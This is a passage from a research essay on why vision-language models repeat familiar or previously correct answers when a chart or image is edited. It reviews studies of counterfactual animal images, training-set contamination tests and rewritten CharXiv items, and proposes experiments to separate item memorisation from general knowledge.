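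The models did no better when the team asked directly about the change. On questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", they scored 100% on the original pictures and 25.11% on the edited ones, well below the 50% that guessing would give.

Item memorisation cannot explain the animal results. An image generator made the pictures of both the ordinary and the edited animals for the study, so the models had never trained on them. The models had learned that pumas have four legs, and they answered four for a puma with five.

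The edits were easy to see. People who looked at an edited animal for two seconds counted its legs correctly 93.75% of the time. With 0.2 seconds, they were right half the time and gave the usual number about a third of the time. The team also trained a probe on the visual encoder of LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small model related to the one in Chartographer. The probe distinguished four-legged from five-legged animals with 95.26% accuracy, but the full model answered "4" for 99.43% of the five-legged ones.

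Recognising the subject seems to trigger the habit. When Vo and colleagues removed the background or replaced it with something unfamiliar, accuracy rose by 21.09 points to 38.14%, and the share of familiar answers fell by 40.58 points to 35.12%. So about half of the lost familiar answers became correct, and the rest became other mistakes. On a chart, those other mistakes would count as noisy updates instead of stale predictions.

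The same effect was stronger in o4-mini. The team showed it labelled pictures of a normal animal and a five-legged one, then warned it that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. Its familiar answers fell from 97% to 13%, but its accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 8.3%. Its habitual answers had hidden that it could not count the legs. With the same help, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.5% to 60.8%.

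Naming the subject also strengthens the habit. When the team printed the subject's name above the picture, average accuracy fell by another 4.49 points. A redrawn chart comes with many such names in its title, labels and question.

A habitual answer can come from a pattern in the image rather than a fact about the world. The team invented grids in which the number of dots or lines in each cell follows a regular pattern, then changed one cell. When models miscounted that cell, 56% of their answers were the number that the pattern predicted. A model that names the biotic panel in the CharXiv question because most of that panel's bars fit the description may be making a similar mistake.

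### Results on newer models

Newer models have improved unevenly. Vo's team later tested GPT-5, which scored 30.72% overall. It got 84.7% of the chess-piece questions right but only 4.8% of the animal ones. Grok-4 scored 17.71%. ByteDance's *Seed 2.0 Official Launch* claims that its Seed2.0 models achieve industry-leading results on the benchmark.

A model may score better on this benchmark without losing the habit in general. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) describes training two small Qwen2.5-VL models to count legs on computer-drawn birds and four-legged animals. Their accuracy on Vo's edited animals rose from 0% to between 22% and 35%, but they improved much less on the other subjects.

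Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, ran a larger test of the same kind on 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. They made 554 pairs of ordinary and edited pictures, such as a rabbit with two ears and one with four, and offered four possible counts for each picture. The models averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the edited ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%. Claude Sonnet 5 had the best score on the ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on the edited ones.

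The models gave the usual count in 77% of their errors on edited pictures. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would produce about 33%, so coincidence is a poor explanation. The team turned off the models' extended reasoning for these tests. Turning it on for four open models raised their accuracy on edited pictures by only 3.8 points.

Showing a model the original image next to the altered one does not reliably improve its accuracy. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 answered 78.3% of questions correctly on original images and 46.7% on altered ones. Many models improved when shown both images, but Claude Sonnet 4 changed little and Gemma-3-12B's accuracy fell by eight points.

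### Claude and the sine wave

Researchers have described this sort of repetition as memorisation before. In *DYNAMATH*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2024) wrote 501 small programs, each of which generates versions of one mathematics question with different numbers, graphs or shapes. They tested models on ten versions of each question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at the time, answered 64.8% of the versions correctly but got all ten right for only 35.3% of the questions.

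One program draws a sine-like wave for a question about its period, the horizontal distance after which the wave repeats. The variants had periods such as π, 2π and 4π, and Claude nearly always answered 2π. Zou and colleagues describe this as a "memorization phenomenon" and count it in 4.1% of the 171 questions that Claude got wrong, or about seven questions.

But 2π is the answer that any student would give from habit. The basic sine function, sin *x*, has a period of 2π, and the general rule is

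$$\text{period of } \sin(bx) = \frac{2\pi}{b} \quad (b > 0)$$

A wave with *b* = 2 repeats after π, and one with *b* = ½ repeats after 4π. A model that recognises a sine wave but doesn't read the axis, or doesn't adjust for *b*, will answer 2π because many textbooks and web pages give that period. Claude would probably have answered 2π even if the developers had removed every copy of the question from its training data.

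The team did not compare models that had trained on the question with models that had not, so the result cannot show that a model memorised that question. They use "memorisation" more broadly, to mean giving the same answer instead of reasoning from general principles. Some of the seven questions may be remembered test items, but the sine wave is not a convincing example.

Another error in the same work can be labelled in more than one way. A program draws the V-shaped graph of |*x* − *a*|, and the model must say whether the function is differentiable at *x* = 0, which means roughly whether the graph is smooth there. The corner of the V is at *x* = *a*, so the answer is no only when *a* is 0. GPT-4o kept placing the corner at 0 after the graph had shifted, and it got seven of eight further shifted variants wrong. The textbook version of this function, |*x*|, has its corner at 0, just as the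 textbook sine wave has a period of 2π, so the mistake could be a habitual answer. Zou and colleagues present it as a failure to read the graph.

"Memorisation" therefore covers two problems that need different remedies. If a model has memorised test items, its score is inflated, and new questions of the same kind would reveal its real ability. If it relies on a textbook default, it will make the same mistake on new questions, and its score on ordinary questions partly reflects real knowledge. Jiang and colleagues allow for both on charts, mentioning memorisation and reliance on parametric knowledge, which means anything a model's parameters hold from training.

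### Answers that are usually right

A model can also learn which answer usually goes with a type of question, whatever the picture shows. In *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016) called the models of their day "stubborn" because they often gave the same answer to a question across many images. They looked at 263 questions, such as "How many zebras?", that people had each asked about at least 25 images. A standard model gave the same answer for at least half the images on 56% of these questions, compared with 42% and 40% for two newer models that could give more weight to particular parts of an image.

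Some of the repeated answers were correct, since many pictures of zebras do contain two. People had also written the questions while looking at the images, which made some answers predictable. They asked "What covers the ground?" only when there was snow, so a model that answered "snow" every time would always be right. On questions where a model gave the same answer for just over half the images, two of the models scored 2 or 3 points above their overall averages, and the third scored almost 13 points above. Agrawal and colleagues concluded that repeating an answer was statistically favourable and, in a sense, correct given the training data.

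Other habitual answers were often right on the same dataset. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports that "tennis" was right for 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is" and "2" for 39% of those beginning "How many". Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" scored 87%.

To remedy this, they built a benchmark of paired images. For each image, question and answer, they showed workers 24 similar photographs and asked them to choose one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other people then supplied the new answer. A model that always gives the same answer to a question must fail on at least one image in each pair. The best model's accuracy fell from 60.4% on the old test to 54.2% on the new one, and recovered to 59.1% when they retrained it on the larger, paired collection.

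Workers could not find a suitable photograph for 22% of the questions. They failed on "What color is the banana?", for example, because the collection had hardly any bananas that weren't yellow. Real photographs therefore rarely test the habitual answers that are most often right. *Yin and Yang* (2015) had avoided this problem by using clipart, which people could rearrange until the answer changed from "yes" to "no". Vo's edited animal images and Chartographer's variants have the same advantage, because their makers can contradict any fact they choose.

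### Old answers on redrawn charts

General knowledge can explain a stale prediction about a chart only if the old answer is plausible without the chart. "Watching TV" is plausible because most people would choose it if asked which of watching TV, playing video games and going to concerts takes up the longest stretch of a person's life.

This could also explain GPT-5.4's two rationales, which looked most like a remembered answer. They give no ages, so a model could write them from general knowledge about people's lives, and they would be much the same for both charts. High claim-reuse scores may therefore partly reflect common knowledge rather than claims remembered from the original chart.

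General knowledge would not suggest other old answers, such as that the staircase in the CharXiv figure has four steps, or that the unmarked bars are all shorter in the "biotic resources" panel. When a model repeats these answers, the main possible explanations are item memorisation, misreading and chance.

Models do not always repeat their old answer when it is a well-known name. One CharXiv question asks which software library had the largest reduction in running time for one operation. The answer was PyTorch, a very widely used library, in the original chart and XLA in one variant. On that variant, Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated "PyTorch", but GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro switched to "MXNet", which was also wrong. Across all variants of this question, the proprietary models made noisy updates 60% of the time and stale predictions 6% of the time.

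The overall figures also suggest that well-known facts do not cause most chart errors. About 91% of the errors in Vo's test and 77% of those in Alzahrani's matched the familiar answer, whereas 22% of the proprietary models' errors on ChartMuseum variants were stale. The tests differ in many ways, and some chart variants kept their old answers, but the gap is large and makes sense if most chart questions have no answer as familiar as the number of legs on a puma.

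General knowledge explains one result that item memorisation explains poorly. GPT-4o made many stale predictions on ChartMuseum, although its pre-training data ended long before anyone wrote the questions. It could still have learned from that data that New York is expensive or that people watch a lot of television.

Model size is less informative. In Vo's test, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL gave the familiar answer more often than the 7-billion-parameter version (68% against 53%), perhaps because it knew more. In Alzahrani's test, larger models in most open model families gave it less often. Chartographer's mixed results across model sizes are therefore not evidence for or against general knowledge.

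### When following the fact is an error

Chartographer's prompt begins "Please answer the question using the chart image." The answer "New York" is therefore wrong whenever the redrawn chart shows San Diego residents spending a larger share of their income on rent, even if New Yorkers spend a larger share in reality.

The model's answer is partly defensible, though, because "Which US city has the highest fraction of income used for rent?" sounds like a question about the world, and the prompt doesn't say that the data are invented. A person who knew the rental market might suspect a mistake in the chart. The most helpful reply would be to answer "San Diego" and add that the figures look wrong, which the rationale allows.

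The published "Watching TV" rationales contain no such doubts. All three models' rationales cite the red bands on the chart as the basis for the answer. Even if the answers came from a true fact, the rationales describe the picture incorrectly, which is an error under any interpretation of the instruction.

Models also keep giving the familiar answer when the instruction is much more explicit. Vo and colleagues told them, "Do not assume from prior knowledge and answer only based on what is visible", and average accuracy rose by 1.87 points. Alzahrani and colleagues warned models that some images were digitally altered and told them to count only what they saw, which raised accuracy on the altered images by 4.3 points. Confusion about whether the question is about the picture or the world can therefore explain only a small part of the problem.

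Relying on general knowledge is often sensible when a chart is hard to read. Suppose, for illustration, that a well-known fact holds in 95% of published charts on a subject, and that a model comparing two bars gets the comparison right 80% of the time. It reads a chart and finds that the bars contradict the fact. The odds that the fact holds after all are

$$\frac{0.95}{0.05} \times \frac{0.20}{0.80} = \frac{19}{4}$$

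or about 83%. On published charts, the model would do better to trust the fact over its own reading. On variants designed to contradict the fact, the same policy produces stale predictions.

If the chart has printed numbers that the model reads correctly 99% of the time, the probability that the fact holds falls to 16%, and the model should trust the chart. Models may not weigh evidence this way, but a model that did would make most of its stale predictions on charts without printed values. It would also be least reliable when a new chart showed something unexpected, even if it had never trained on a benchmark.

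## What models do when they are known to have trained on the benchmark

To be certain that a model has seen the test items, researchers can train it on them and compare it with the same model before that training. According to *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), such experiments with text give clear evidence that language models memorise benchmark items and use them. In *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, Park, Cai and colleagues (2025) did the same with vision-language models, then tested them on edited pictures whose correct answers had changed. They used multiple-choice questions about general images rather than charts, but the test follows the same logic as Chartographer's.

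### Editing a picture to change the answer

One item in RealWorldQA, a benchmark of everyday scenes, shows a road sign and asks for the speed limit. The options are 25, 35 and 45, and the answer is 35. To alter the item, Park and colleagues pick another option at random, in this case 45. GPT-4o receives the picture, the question and the new answer, and describes a picture in which 45 would be correct. The image generator Flux then draws a picture from that description, while an add-on called ControlNet keeps it close to the outlines of the original. The new picture shows much the same road with a different number on the sign.

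Image generators often garble text and fine geometry, so some of the new pictures did not show the new answer. The team checked the pictures by hand and kept those with one clear answer, even if they looked odd. This left 440 of the 765 items in RealWorldQA and 495 of the 1,500 in MMStar, a second benchmark whose questions also require the picture. (The MMStar figure is 478 in one passage, but the percentages fit 495.) Untrained models scored within five points of their full-benchmark scores on the original versions of the remaining items.

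The altered items should be no harder than the originals. The question and options stay the same, and GPT-4o's description emphasises the detail that decides the answer, so a small, blurred sign may become a large, legible one. The filter also removes unclear altered pictures but not unclear originals. Clean models, which the team had not trained on the benchmark, did at least as well on the altered items as on the originals. On MMStar, LLaVA-v1.5-7B rose from 37.8% to 69.3%. The margin was much smaller on RealWorldQA, where Qwen2-VL-7B gained only four questions out of 440.

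Park and colleagues propose the rule that a model has probably trained on the benchmark if it scores lower on the altered items than on the originals.

### Scores after training on the test

The team trained both models on the original pictures, questions and answers for one to three epochs, or full passes through the data. They adjusted the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the model, to make sure that the test scores rose. In some runs they updated the model's own parameters. In others they used low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA), which leaves those parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones. These are the MMStar results for Qwen2-VL-7B with LoRA:

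| Training on the test items | Original pictures | Altered pictures | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 78.2% | +16.2 |
| One epoch | 78.4% | 71.3% | −7.1 |
| Two epochs | 94.1% | 65.3% | −28.9 |
| Three epochs | 96.0% | 63.6% | −32.3 |

It is somewhat unclear which benchmarks the models were trained on. The main results attribute these figures to training on MMStar alone, but an appendix gives identical figures for training on a mix of six benchmarks that includes MMStar. For MMStar alone, the appendix reports 91.5% on the originals and 67.5% on the altered pictures after three epochs. In both cases the model had trained on every test item, and the pattern is the same.

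Every model the team trained on a multiple-choice benchmark scored lower on the altered pictures than on the originals, and the drop usually grew with more epochs. The drop was also larger for a larger model. After three epochs of LoRA fine-tuning on RealWorldQA, LLaVA-v1.5-7B dropped by 34.8 points and the 13-billion-parameter version by 42.3.

This is causal evidence, which Chartographer lacks. Each comparison uses the same pictures and starting model and changes only the training, so training on test items can make a model fail when the picture changes.

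Most of the swing in the table, however, comes from the original pictures. Clean Qwen2-VL-7B got 307 of the 495 originals right and 387 of the altered versions. After three epochs of training on the originals, it got 475 and 315 right, a gain of 168 and a loss of 72. Only the loss on the altered versions bears on whether a memorised answer overrides what a new picture shows.

In one case, the rule correctly flags a model that read the altered pictures about as well as it had before training. OpenAI's o3 model did the filtering instead of people, which left 294 RealWorldQA items. Three epochs of LoRA raised Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy from 74.1% to 79.6% on the originals and lowered it from 74.8% to 74.1% on the altered pictures, a difference of two questions.

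### What the models had memorised

Park and colleagues also trained models on reworded questions. GPT-4o wrote three paraphrases of each question, and the team kept the one that shared the fewest five-word sequences with the original. After three epochs of LoRA on the reworded MMStar questions, Qwen2-VL-7B scored 85.7% on the original wording and 63.7% on the altered pictures. What the model learned from the reworded questions therefore carried over to the original wording, and removing only exact copies of the questions from the training data would not prevent this.

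Part of what models learn does not depend on the picture. Without the picture, clean LLaVA-v1.5-7B got 19.4% of the MMStar questions right, and 30.5% after three epochs of LoRA. With the picture, the trained model got 54.3%.

Another check rotates the answer options and gives credit only if the model is right in every order. Clean Qwen2-VL-7B scored 56.0% under this rule. The LoRA model that scored 96.0% on the ordinary test fell to 55.8%, losing its whole advantage over the clean model. It had probably learned to link many of the items to a letter or a position. When the team instead trained the whole language model inside Qwen2-VL-7B, the score fell only from 99.0% to 92.7%, which suggests that this version had learned the answers themselves.

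Chartographer's chart questions have no lettered options, so to answer from memory a model has to remember the answer itself, such as "New York" or "Watching TV", rather than a letter such as "B". Some of the memorisation that Park's team produced therefore has no equivalent in Chartographer.

### Real photographs

A model might fail on altered pictures because the image generator made them look strange. To rule this out, Park and colleagues repeated the experiment with photographs from *NaturalBench* (2024). That benchmark pairs similar photographs that image-matching models confuse, then asks a two-option question with a different answer for each, such as "Are the two people looking in the same direction?" The team trained LLaVA-v1.5-7B on one photograph from each pair and tested it on the other.

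The clean model scored 65.6% on the first set of photographs and 65.9% on the second. After three epochs of standard fine-tuning, it scored 98.6% on the photographs it had trained on and 53.1% on their partners. Strange-looking pictures can't explain this gap, because the clean model scored about the same on both sets.

Each question has two options, and the two photographs in a pair have opposite answers, so any wrong answer to the second photograph is the right answer to the first. The trained model must therefore have made stale predictions on at least 45.6% of the pairs (98.6% minus 53.1%, before rounding). The clean model got 34.1% of the second photographs wrong, so its rate was at most that. Training on the items clearly produced more stale predictions.

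But it is less clear that the model was recalling answers when it made stale predictions. A model that always gave its memorised answer would get the second photograph wrong in almost every pair, and this one got it right in just over half. The team's project page compares the model's performance to random guessing. A model that had memorised the answers for the first photographs and chose at random between two answers for the second ones would make stale predictions on about half the pairs, without carrying over any answers. A model that recalled its old answer half the time and read the photograph correctly the other half would score the same.

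*NaturalBench* gives evidence that fine-tuning on such material need not ruin a model's reading. After LLaVA-1.5 was trained on half of the benchmark, with both photographs of each pair included, the share of complete sets (two photographs and two questions) it got right in the other half rose by nine points. Training on both photographs makes the model look, because the question alone doesn't give away the answer, whereas a model trained on only one can learn the answer from the question and ignore the picture. The two teams used different training settings, so the comparison is only suggestive.

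### Damage from the training itself

Some other results do look like damage. In one run, the team trained all of LLaVA-v1.5-7B's parameters on the 11,280-item mix of six benchmarks. After one epoch, its score fell from 37.8% to 32.2% on the original MMStar pictures and from 69.3% to 30.4% on the altered ones. Memorised answers cannot explain this, because the model did worse even on the items it had trained on. The rule still counts the run as a successful detection, since 30.4% is lower than 32.2%.

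The runs with reworded questions show the same pattern. With standard fine-tuning on reworded MMStar questions, LLaVA-v1.5-7B's score on the altered pictures rose from 46.1% after one epoch to 58.0% after three. Its score on the originals rose faster, from 47.3% to 62.4%, so the gap widened even though the model was improving on both. Nearly all the harm came in the first epoch, when the model had memorised least. A growing gap is therefore good evidence of growing memorisation, but it doesn't mean that a model is giving its old answers more often.

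Fine-tuning can change how a model answers questions quite unlike the items it trained on. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that plain LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "0" to 70% of the counting questions in an unrelated benchmark when the image was blank. Versions fine-tuned on other material did so for between 16% and 39% of the questions. Park and colleagues give no scores for their trained models on unrelated benchmarks, which would have shown how much general ability the models lost in training.

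Training on the benchmark can also improve a model's results on changed versions of the images. In a test without answer options, models described 500 generated images, and GPT-4o judged whether each description was closer to the correct caption or to that of a similar image with a few details changed. Clean LLaVA-v1.5-7B got 76.9% of the changed images right, and every trained version got at least 85.8%. After three epochs, the trained models did better than the clean model on both sets of images, but the rule still flags them because they did slightly worse on the changed images than on the ones they had trained on. It did not flag three versions trained for a single epoch. Park and colleagues attribute the weaker signal to the unlimited range of possible answers. Chart questions also allow an unlimited range of answers.

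### Nobody has counted the repeated answers

Jiang and colleagues separate errors that repeat the old answer from other errors. Park and colleagues report only accuracy, in both the main results and the appendices, so nobody has published how many errors on MMStar and RealWorldQA repeat the leaked answer. Suppose the leaked answer is 35 but the sign in the image now reads 45. A model trained on the benchmark may be recalling the leaked answer if it answers 35 but not if it answers 25, and both errors lower its score by the same amount.

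Counting the errors that match the leaked answer could help distinguish recall from guessing. After three epochs of training, Qwen2-VL-7B made 180 errors on the altered MMStar pictures, 72 more than the clean model. If training had only made the model guess more, about a third of the 180 errors, or 60, would match by chance, assuming four options per question. If all 72 extra errors were recalled answers and the other 108 were spread evenly over the wrong options, 36 of those would also match, for a total of 108, or 60%. The team has released its code and altered images, so anyone can rerun the models and check.

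### One pass through a large training set

Leaked test items are more likely to appear once or a few times among many other training examples than to be trained on three times in a row. To imitate this, Park and colleagues mixed RealWorldQA into the roughly 665,000 examples used for LLaVA's instruction training and trained LLaVA-v1.5-7B on the mixture for one epoch. RealWorldQA made up about 0.1% of the data.

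| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Original pictures | Altered pictures | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 52.0% | 56.4% | +4.3 |
| RealWorldQA mixed in | 51.8% | 50.0% | −1.8 |

The team counts this as a detection, but the evidence is weak. A drop of 1.8 points is eight questions out of 440. With about half the questions wrong on each set, chance could easily produce a difference that small.

There is also no sign of memorisation on the original pictures, where the model trained on the answers got one fewer right than the clean model. It got 28 fewer right on the altered pictures, but if it had not retained the leaked answers, it could not have been repeating them there. The gap may instead come from other differences in how the two models were trained. The clean model's scores match those reported elsewhere in the paper for the published LLaVA-v1.5-7B, so it was probably not a second run on the same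 data without RealWorldQA.

This case most resembles a benchmark chart somewhere in a web-scale collection, and it produced the weakest result. That result fits the text experiments by Bordt and colleagues, in which a few exposures had little effect after enough further training.

### When the altered picture no longer looks like the original

Park and colleagues describe one way their method fails. Sometimes the generator changes the picture so much that it no longer resembles the original, and a contaminated model then answers correctly for both versions. They give a single example.

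This fits shallow visual matching, in which a picture's overall look triggers recall and the model reads the picture when that trigger is missing. It fits less well with the idea that training damaged the model's reading in general, because a damaged model should also struggle with unfamiliar pictures. But the team chose the example to illustrate the point, and a model can be right by luck when there are only a few options. They do not report how the error rate varies with the degree of resemblance.

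A contaminated model can therefore pass the test. On charts, this could hide memorisation in variants whose bars or lines have moved far from their original positions, although the unchanged colours, labels and question could still prompt the old answer.

### From "memorisation causes failure" to "failure shows memorisation"

Park's experiments show how often contaminated models fail on altered pictures. To conclude that a failing model is contaminated, one also needs to know how often clean models fail, and on charts they seem to fail very often. All 15 models that Jiang and colleagues tested scored lower on the ChartMuseum variants than on the original charts. Park's rule would flag all of them, including the seven that predate the benchmark's questions.

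The rule fails there because it requires the altered items to be no harder than the originals. Park and colleagues wrote descriptions that made the new answer stand out, and removed the pictures in which it didn't. Chartographer's generators do neither, and can move a peak to a month with no label on the axis. Edits that contradict a familiar expectation also lower scores, as they generally did in *Seeing What Is Actually There*.

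Even on its own benchmarks, the rule has been tested for false alarms on only a few models. The team had three clean models and added GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Phi-3.5-V and InternVL-2.5. These four all did better on the altered pictures, but the team could only assume that they had not been trained on the benchmarks. Even if the rule wrongly flagged one clean model in three, all seven would still pass about 6% of the time.

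The team sees an advantage in not needing a clean model for comparison. But the method can do without one only after someone has used clean models to show that the altered items are no harder than the originals, and nobody has shown this for redrawn charts. Xu (2026) reached a similar view of other detectors in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks*. Several failed when Xu added controls, and Xu advises against relying on two common leakage signals without an outside baseline that predates the material being tested. For ChartMuseum, the seven older models come close to such a baseline.

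## Experiments that could separate the explanations

A developer can search its own training data for benchmark questions. Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos Preview and described the results in the model's system card, a report on its testing, in April 2026. The company had already removed training examples whose images matched a test image. It then searched for CharXiv items with distinctive answers and found most of the question-answer pairs in the training data as text. The model was therefore exposed to these answers, but it remains unclear whether they raised its score.

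### Rewritten CharXiv questions

To estimate the effect, Anthropic rewrote 100 CharXiv items by hand, altering either the question or the image so that the correct answer changed but the difficulty stayed about the same. For example, a question might ask for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Claude Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the rewritten items than on the originals. *Benchmark Contamination*, an online summary of the card, describes the differences as slight. Anthropic concluded that contamination was unlikely to have contributed meaningfully to Claude Mythos Preview's score on the public CharXiv questions. That score was 86.1% without tools, compared with 73.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

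This is good evidence against a large effect. If Claude had answered many of the originals only from memory, it should have lost those points when the answers changed. A smaller effect could still be hidden if the rewritten items were a little easier. Scores from a model that had never seen the originals would have tested this, but Anthropic gives none. All three models answered the same 100 rewritten items, so their agreement doesn't rule this out either.

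A comparison of average scores can also miss stale predictions. In the Chartographer results, GPT-4.1 mini scored 41.2% on the original CharXiv charts and 47.6% on the variants, so it would pass Anthropic's test. But it also had the second-highest stale rate of the proprietary models on CharXiv. As Jiang and colleagues point out, gains on questions a model first got wrong can offset losses on questions it first got right.

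Anthropic could look for stale predictions by counting how many wrong answers to the rewritten items match the original answers. The items with edited images would be the most useful, because a model that had linked a question's wording to an answer might not give that answer if the wording changed.

Anthropic left another benchmark, MMMU-Pro, a successor to MMMU, out of the card. It had found a large fraction of the benchmark's images in its training data, mainly through textbooks, homework-help sites and crawled documents. Few of the questions could be rewritten at a similar difficulty, so Anthropic could not estimate the effect on scores. Charts suit this kind of test unusually well, because one can change a bar without making the question harder.

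Five months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 listed no section on contamination and no CharXiv results; its chart test is Chartography.

### Redrawn Wikipedia diagrams

*CHIMERA* (Chi, Hou and colleagues, 2025) tested for memorised diagrams by redrawing them. The team collected 7,500 diagrams from Wikipedia, including bar charts and line graphs, because models had probably trained on them. They used Google's Gemini to reduce each diagram to short statements of how one thing relates to another, then drew the statements as a plain network and wrote them out as sentences. Fifteen open models answered multiple-choice questions about 1,500 of the diagrams, shown as the original image, the network and the sentences.

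The network leaves out the clutter of the original, so a model that reads pictures should find the network easier. If the model does better on the original, it may be remembering that picture. The table gives the average accuracy for four kinds of question.

| Form | Recognising elements | Relations | Background knowledge | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original diagram | 80.6% | 85.8% | 87.7% | 85.7% |
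| Redrawn network | 76.1% | 84.2% | 88.0% | 84.6% |
| Sentences | 89.5% | 91.4% | 92.9% | 90.1% |

Overall, the models scored about two points higher on the originals, and Chi and colleagues conclude that the models make slight use of memorised pictures. But the redrawn networks may have lost information. Four people checked 300 of the diagrams and found that the statements left out or misstated something essential in 14% to 29% of them, depending on the checker. That could lower the scores on the networks by two points even if the models had memorised nothing. A complete network might also be much easier than the original, in which case two points would underestimate the effect of memorisation.

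Chartographer's reconstructions allow a closer comparison because they keep the chart's form. If models relied on remembering the exact picture, new fonts and colours should lower their scores. On CharXiv, the proprietary models instead scored higher on the reconstructions (65.0%) than on the originals (59.2%), probably in part because the redrawn images were sharper. However, neither comparison can produce a stale prediction.

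Chi and colleagues found larger effects from language. The models did worst at recognising elements, which should be the easiest task, and about five points better on the other questions. Chi and colleagues infer that models use general knowledge to fill in what they cannot recognise. The evidence for this is weak because the harder tasks might have had easier answer options.

Their test with a blank image is more convincing. On the recognition questions, some models did about as well without the diagram as with it, and the team puts the overall effect at about 15%. When asked which colour represents the television channel ITV4, LLaMA-90B correctly chose teal, reasoning that ITV4 would have a distinctive colour. Gemini generated the questions for the study, so the models could not have memorised them.

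### Questions without the chart

Removing the image seems an obvious test for memorisation, since a model that answers correctly without the chart must have got the answer elsewhere. *See or Recall* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to GPT-4o and also replaced names in the chart and question with letters, so that a question about Apple, Huawei, Samsung and Lenovo became one about A, H, S and L.

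They started with VLAT, a test of how well people read charts, which has 53 questions about 12 charts. They also made charts in the same format with random data, and drew a sample of 50 ChartQA questions. These are GPT-4o's scores:

| Questions | Chart with names | Chart without names | Names only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLAT | 57.6% | 55.2% | 42.7% | 37.4% |
| VLAT format, random data | 44.2% | 62.4% | 39.3% | 38.5% |
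| ChartQA sample | 92% | 86% | 14% | 0% |

(For the random data, the paper's text gives 42.4% and 62.8% for the first two figures.)

The ChartQA result limits how much memory could have helped GPT-4o. In a larger run of 1,250 machine-made questions, whose answers come from Statista's summaries, it answered 84.5% correctly with the chart, and about 16% of all the questions correctly both with and without it. One question asks how many dollars dog owners spent on pet food per year in 2020, and the answer is 442. A model that gives such a number without the chart has probably learned it from a specific source, unlike an answer such as "New York", which it could have learned from many sources.

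When the chart data are random, names can lead a model to an answer that contradicts the chart. One question asked which company had the smallest share of the smartphone market. The correct answer was Apple, but GPT-4o answered that the pie chart showed Lenovo as the smallest, as it was in the real market. GPT-4o was right in 30% of runs with the company names and in every run when letters replaced them.

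GPT-4o's answer of "Lenovo" closely resembles a stale prediction, and the experiment shows that the names caused it. But GPT-4o could have learned the answer from news about the phone industry or from the VLAT question itself, because the random version keeps VLAT's subjects and format. Replacing the names removes both influences at once, so this experiment can't separate general knowledge from memorisation of the item.

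Models can also infer the answer from the options. For VLAT's question about the range of oil prices in 2015, GPT-4o was right in 97% of runs without the chart and 67% with it. It was still right in 90% of runs when the question mentioned neither oil nor 2015. GPT-4o picked 37.04 to 60.95 because that option combined the ranges in two of the others.

A model can score highly without images even if it has not memorised the items. *MathSight* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) used 661 university-level mathematics problems with figures from a company's private documents. Qwen3-VL-235B scored 50.5% without the figures and 40.9% with them. The problems had never been public in that form, although some may resemble textbook exercises. The sizes of these effects are doubtful, because Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 61.7% without figures in the same comparison, well above its much larger successor.

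Anthropic had a similar difficulty with BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. Claude Mythos Preview answered 24.0% of the questions correctly with no web access and its extended thinking turned off. In some of its longer replies, it worked out the answer by elimination from general knowledge. Among replies of up to 5,000 tokens, 15.1% were correct, which Anthropic considers a better upper limit on memorisation.

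The test can also miss memorised answers, because a model that has linked an answer to a picture may not recall it when the picture is removed. The model that Park and colleagues trained on MMStar did much better with the pictures than without them, so the blank test would have found only part of what the model had learned.

### Five tests for stale predictions

No published study has combined the methods below to find the cause of stale predictions on charts. The five designs are proposals, although some adapt methods researchers have used for other purposes. The designs use the rent chart, on which the original answer was New York and the correct answer after the data change is San Diego.

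One experiment is to ask the rent question many times without the chart and compare how often the model answers "New York" with how often it does so when shown the redrawn chart. If the model rarely gives the old answer without a chart but often gives it with the redrawn one, something in the picture must be prompting it. If it answers "New York" either way, the picture may not matter. To separate a remembered question from common knowledge, one can show the model only the first half of the question and ask for the rest, because a model may know that New York is expensive without being able to reproduce the exact wording of a benchmark question.

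One experiment would test a model on charts made after its training. Anthropic gives June 2026 as the knowledge cutoff for Claude Fable 5.1, so its training data should not include a chart first drawn in November 2026. If the model makes as many stale predictions on new charts as on published ones, memorised items are not needed to explain those predictions. The new charts should cover similar subjects to the published ones, because general knowledge would still help a model answer questions about a new chart on rent. Using invented cities in some of the new charts would remove that help.

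**The size of the edit could be varied.** In the first version, San Diego would barely overtake New York. Later versions would widen the gap in steps until New York's rent is a small part of its income. A model that reads the chart coarsely should stop answering "New York" as the gap grows. A memorised answer should persist longer, because the question, the city names and the design do not change. It may not persist indefinitely, because Park and colleagues found that a contaminated model could answer correctly once the picture looked different enough.

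**One test is to swap the labels** "New York" and "San Diego" on the original chart without moving any bars. The correct answer becomes San Diego, which now labels New York's old bars. A model that relies on the chart's overall look will choose the same bars as before, read the new label and answer correctly. A model that answers "New York" is repeating the old word rather than choosing the old position. The word could come from the benchmark or from general knowledge, so this test works best on charts whose answers are not well known, such as the one with the biotic resources panel. Models can also fail to read a changed label, as *LegendBench* found on new charts, so the same swap on unpublished charts is a necessary control.

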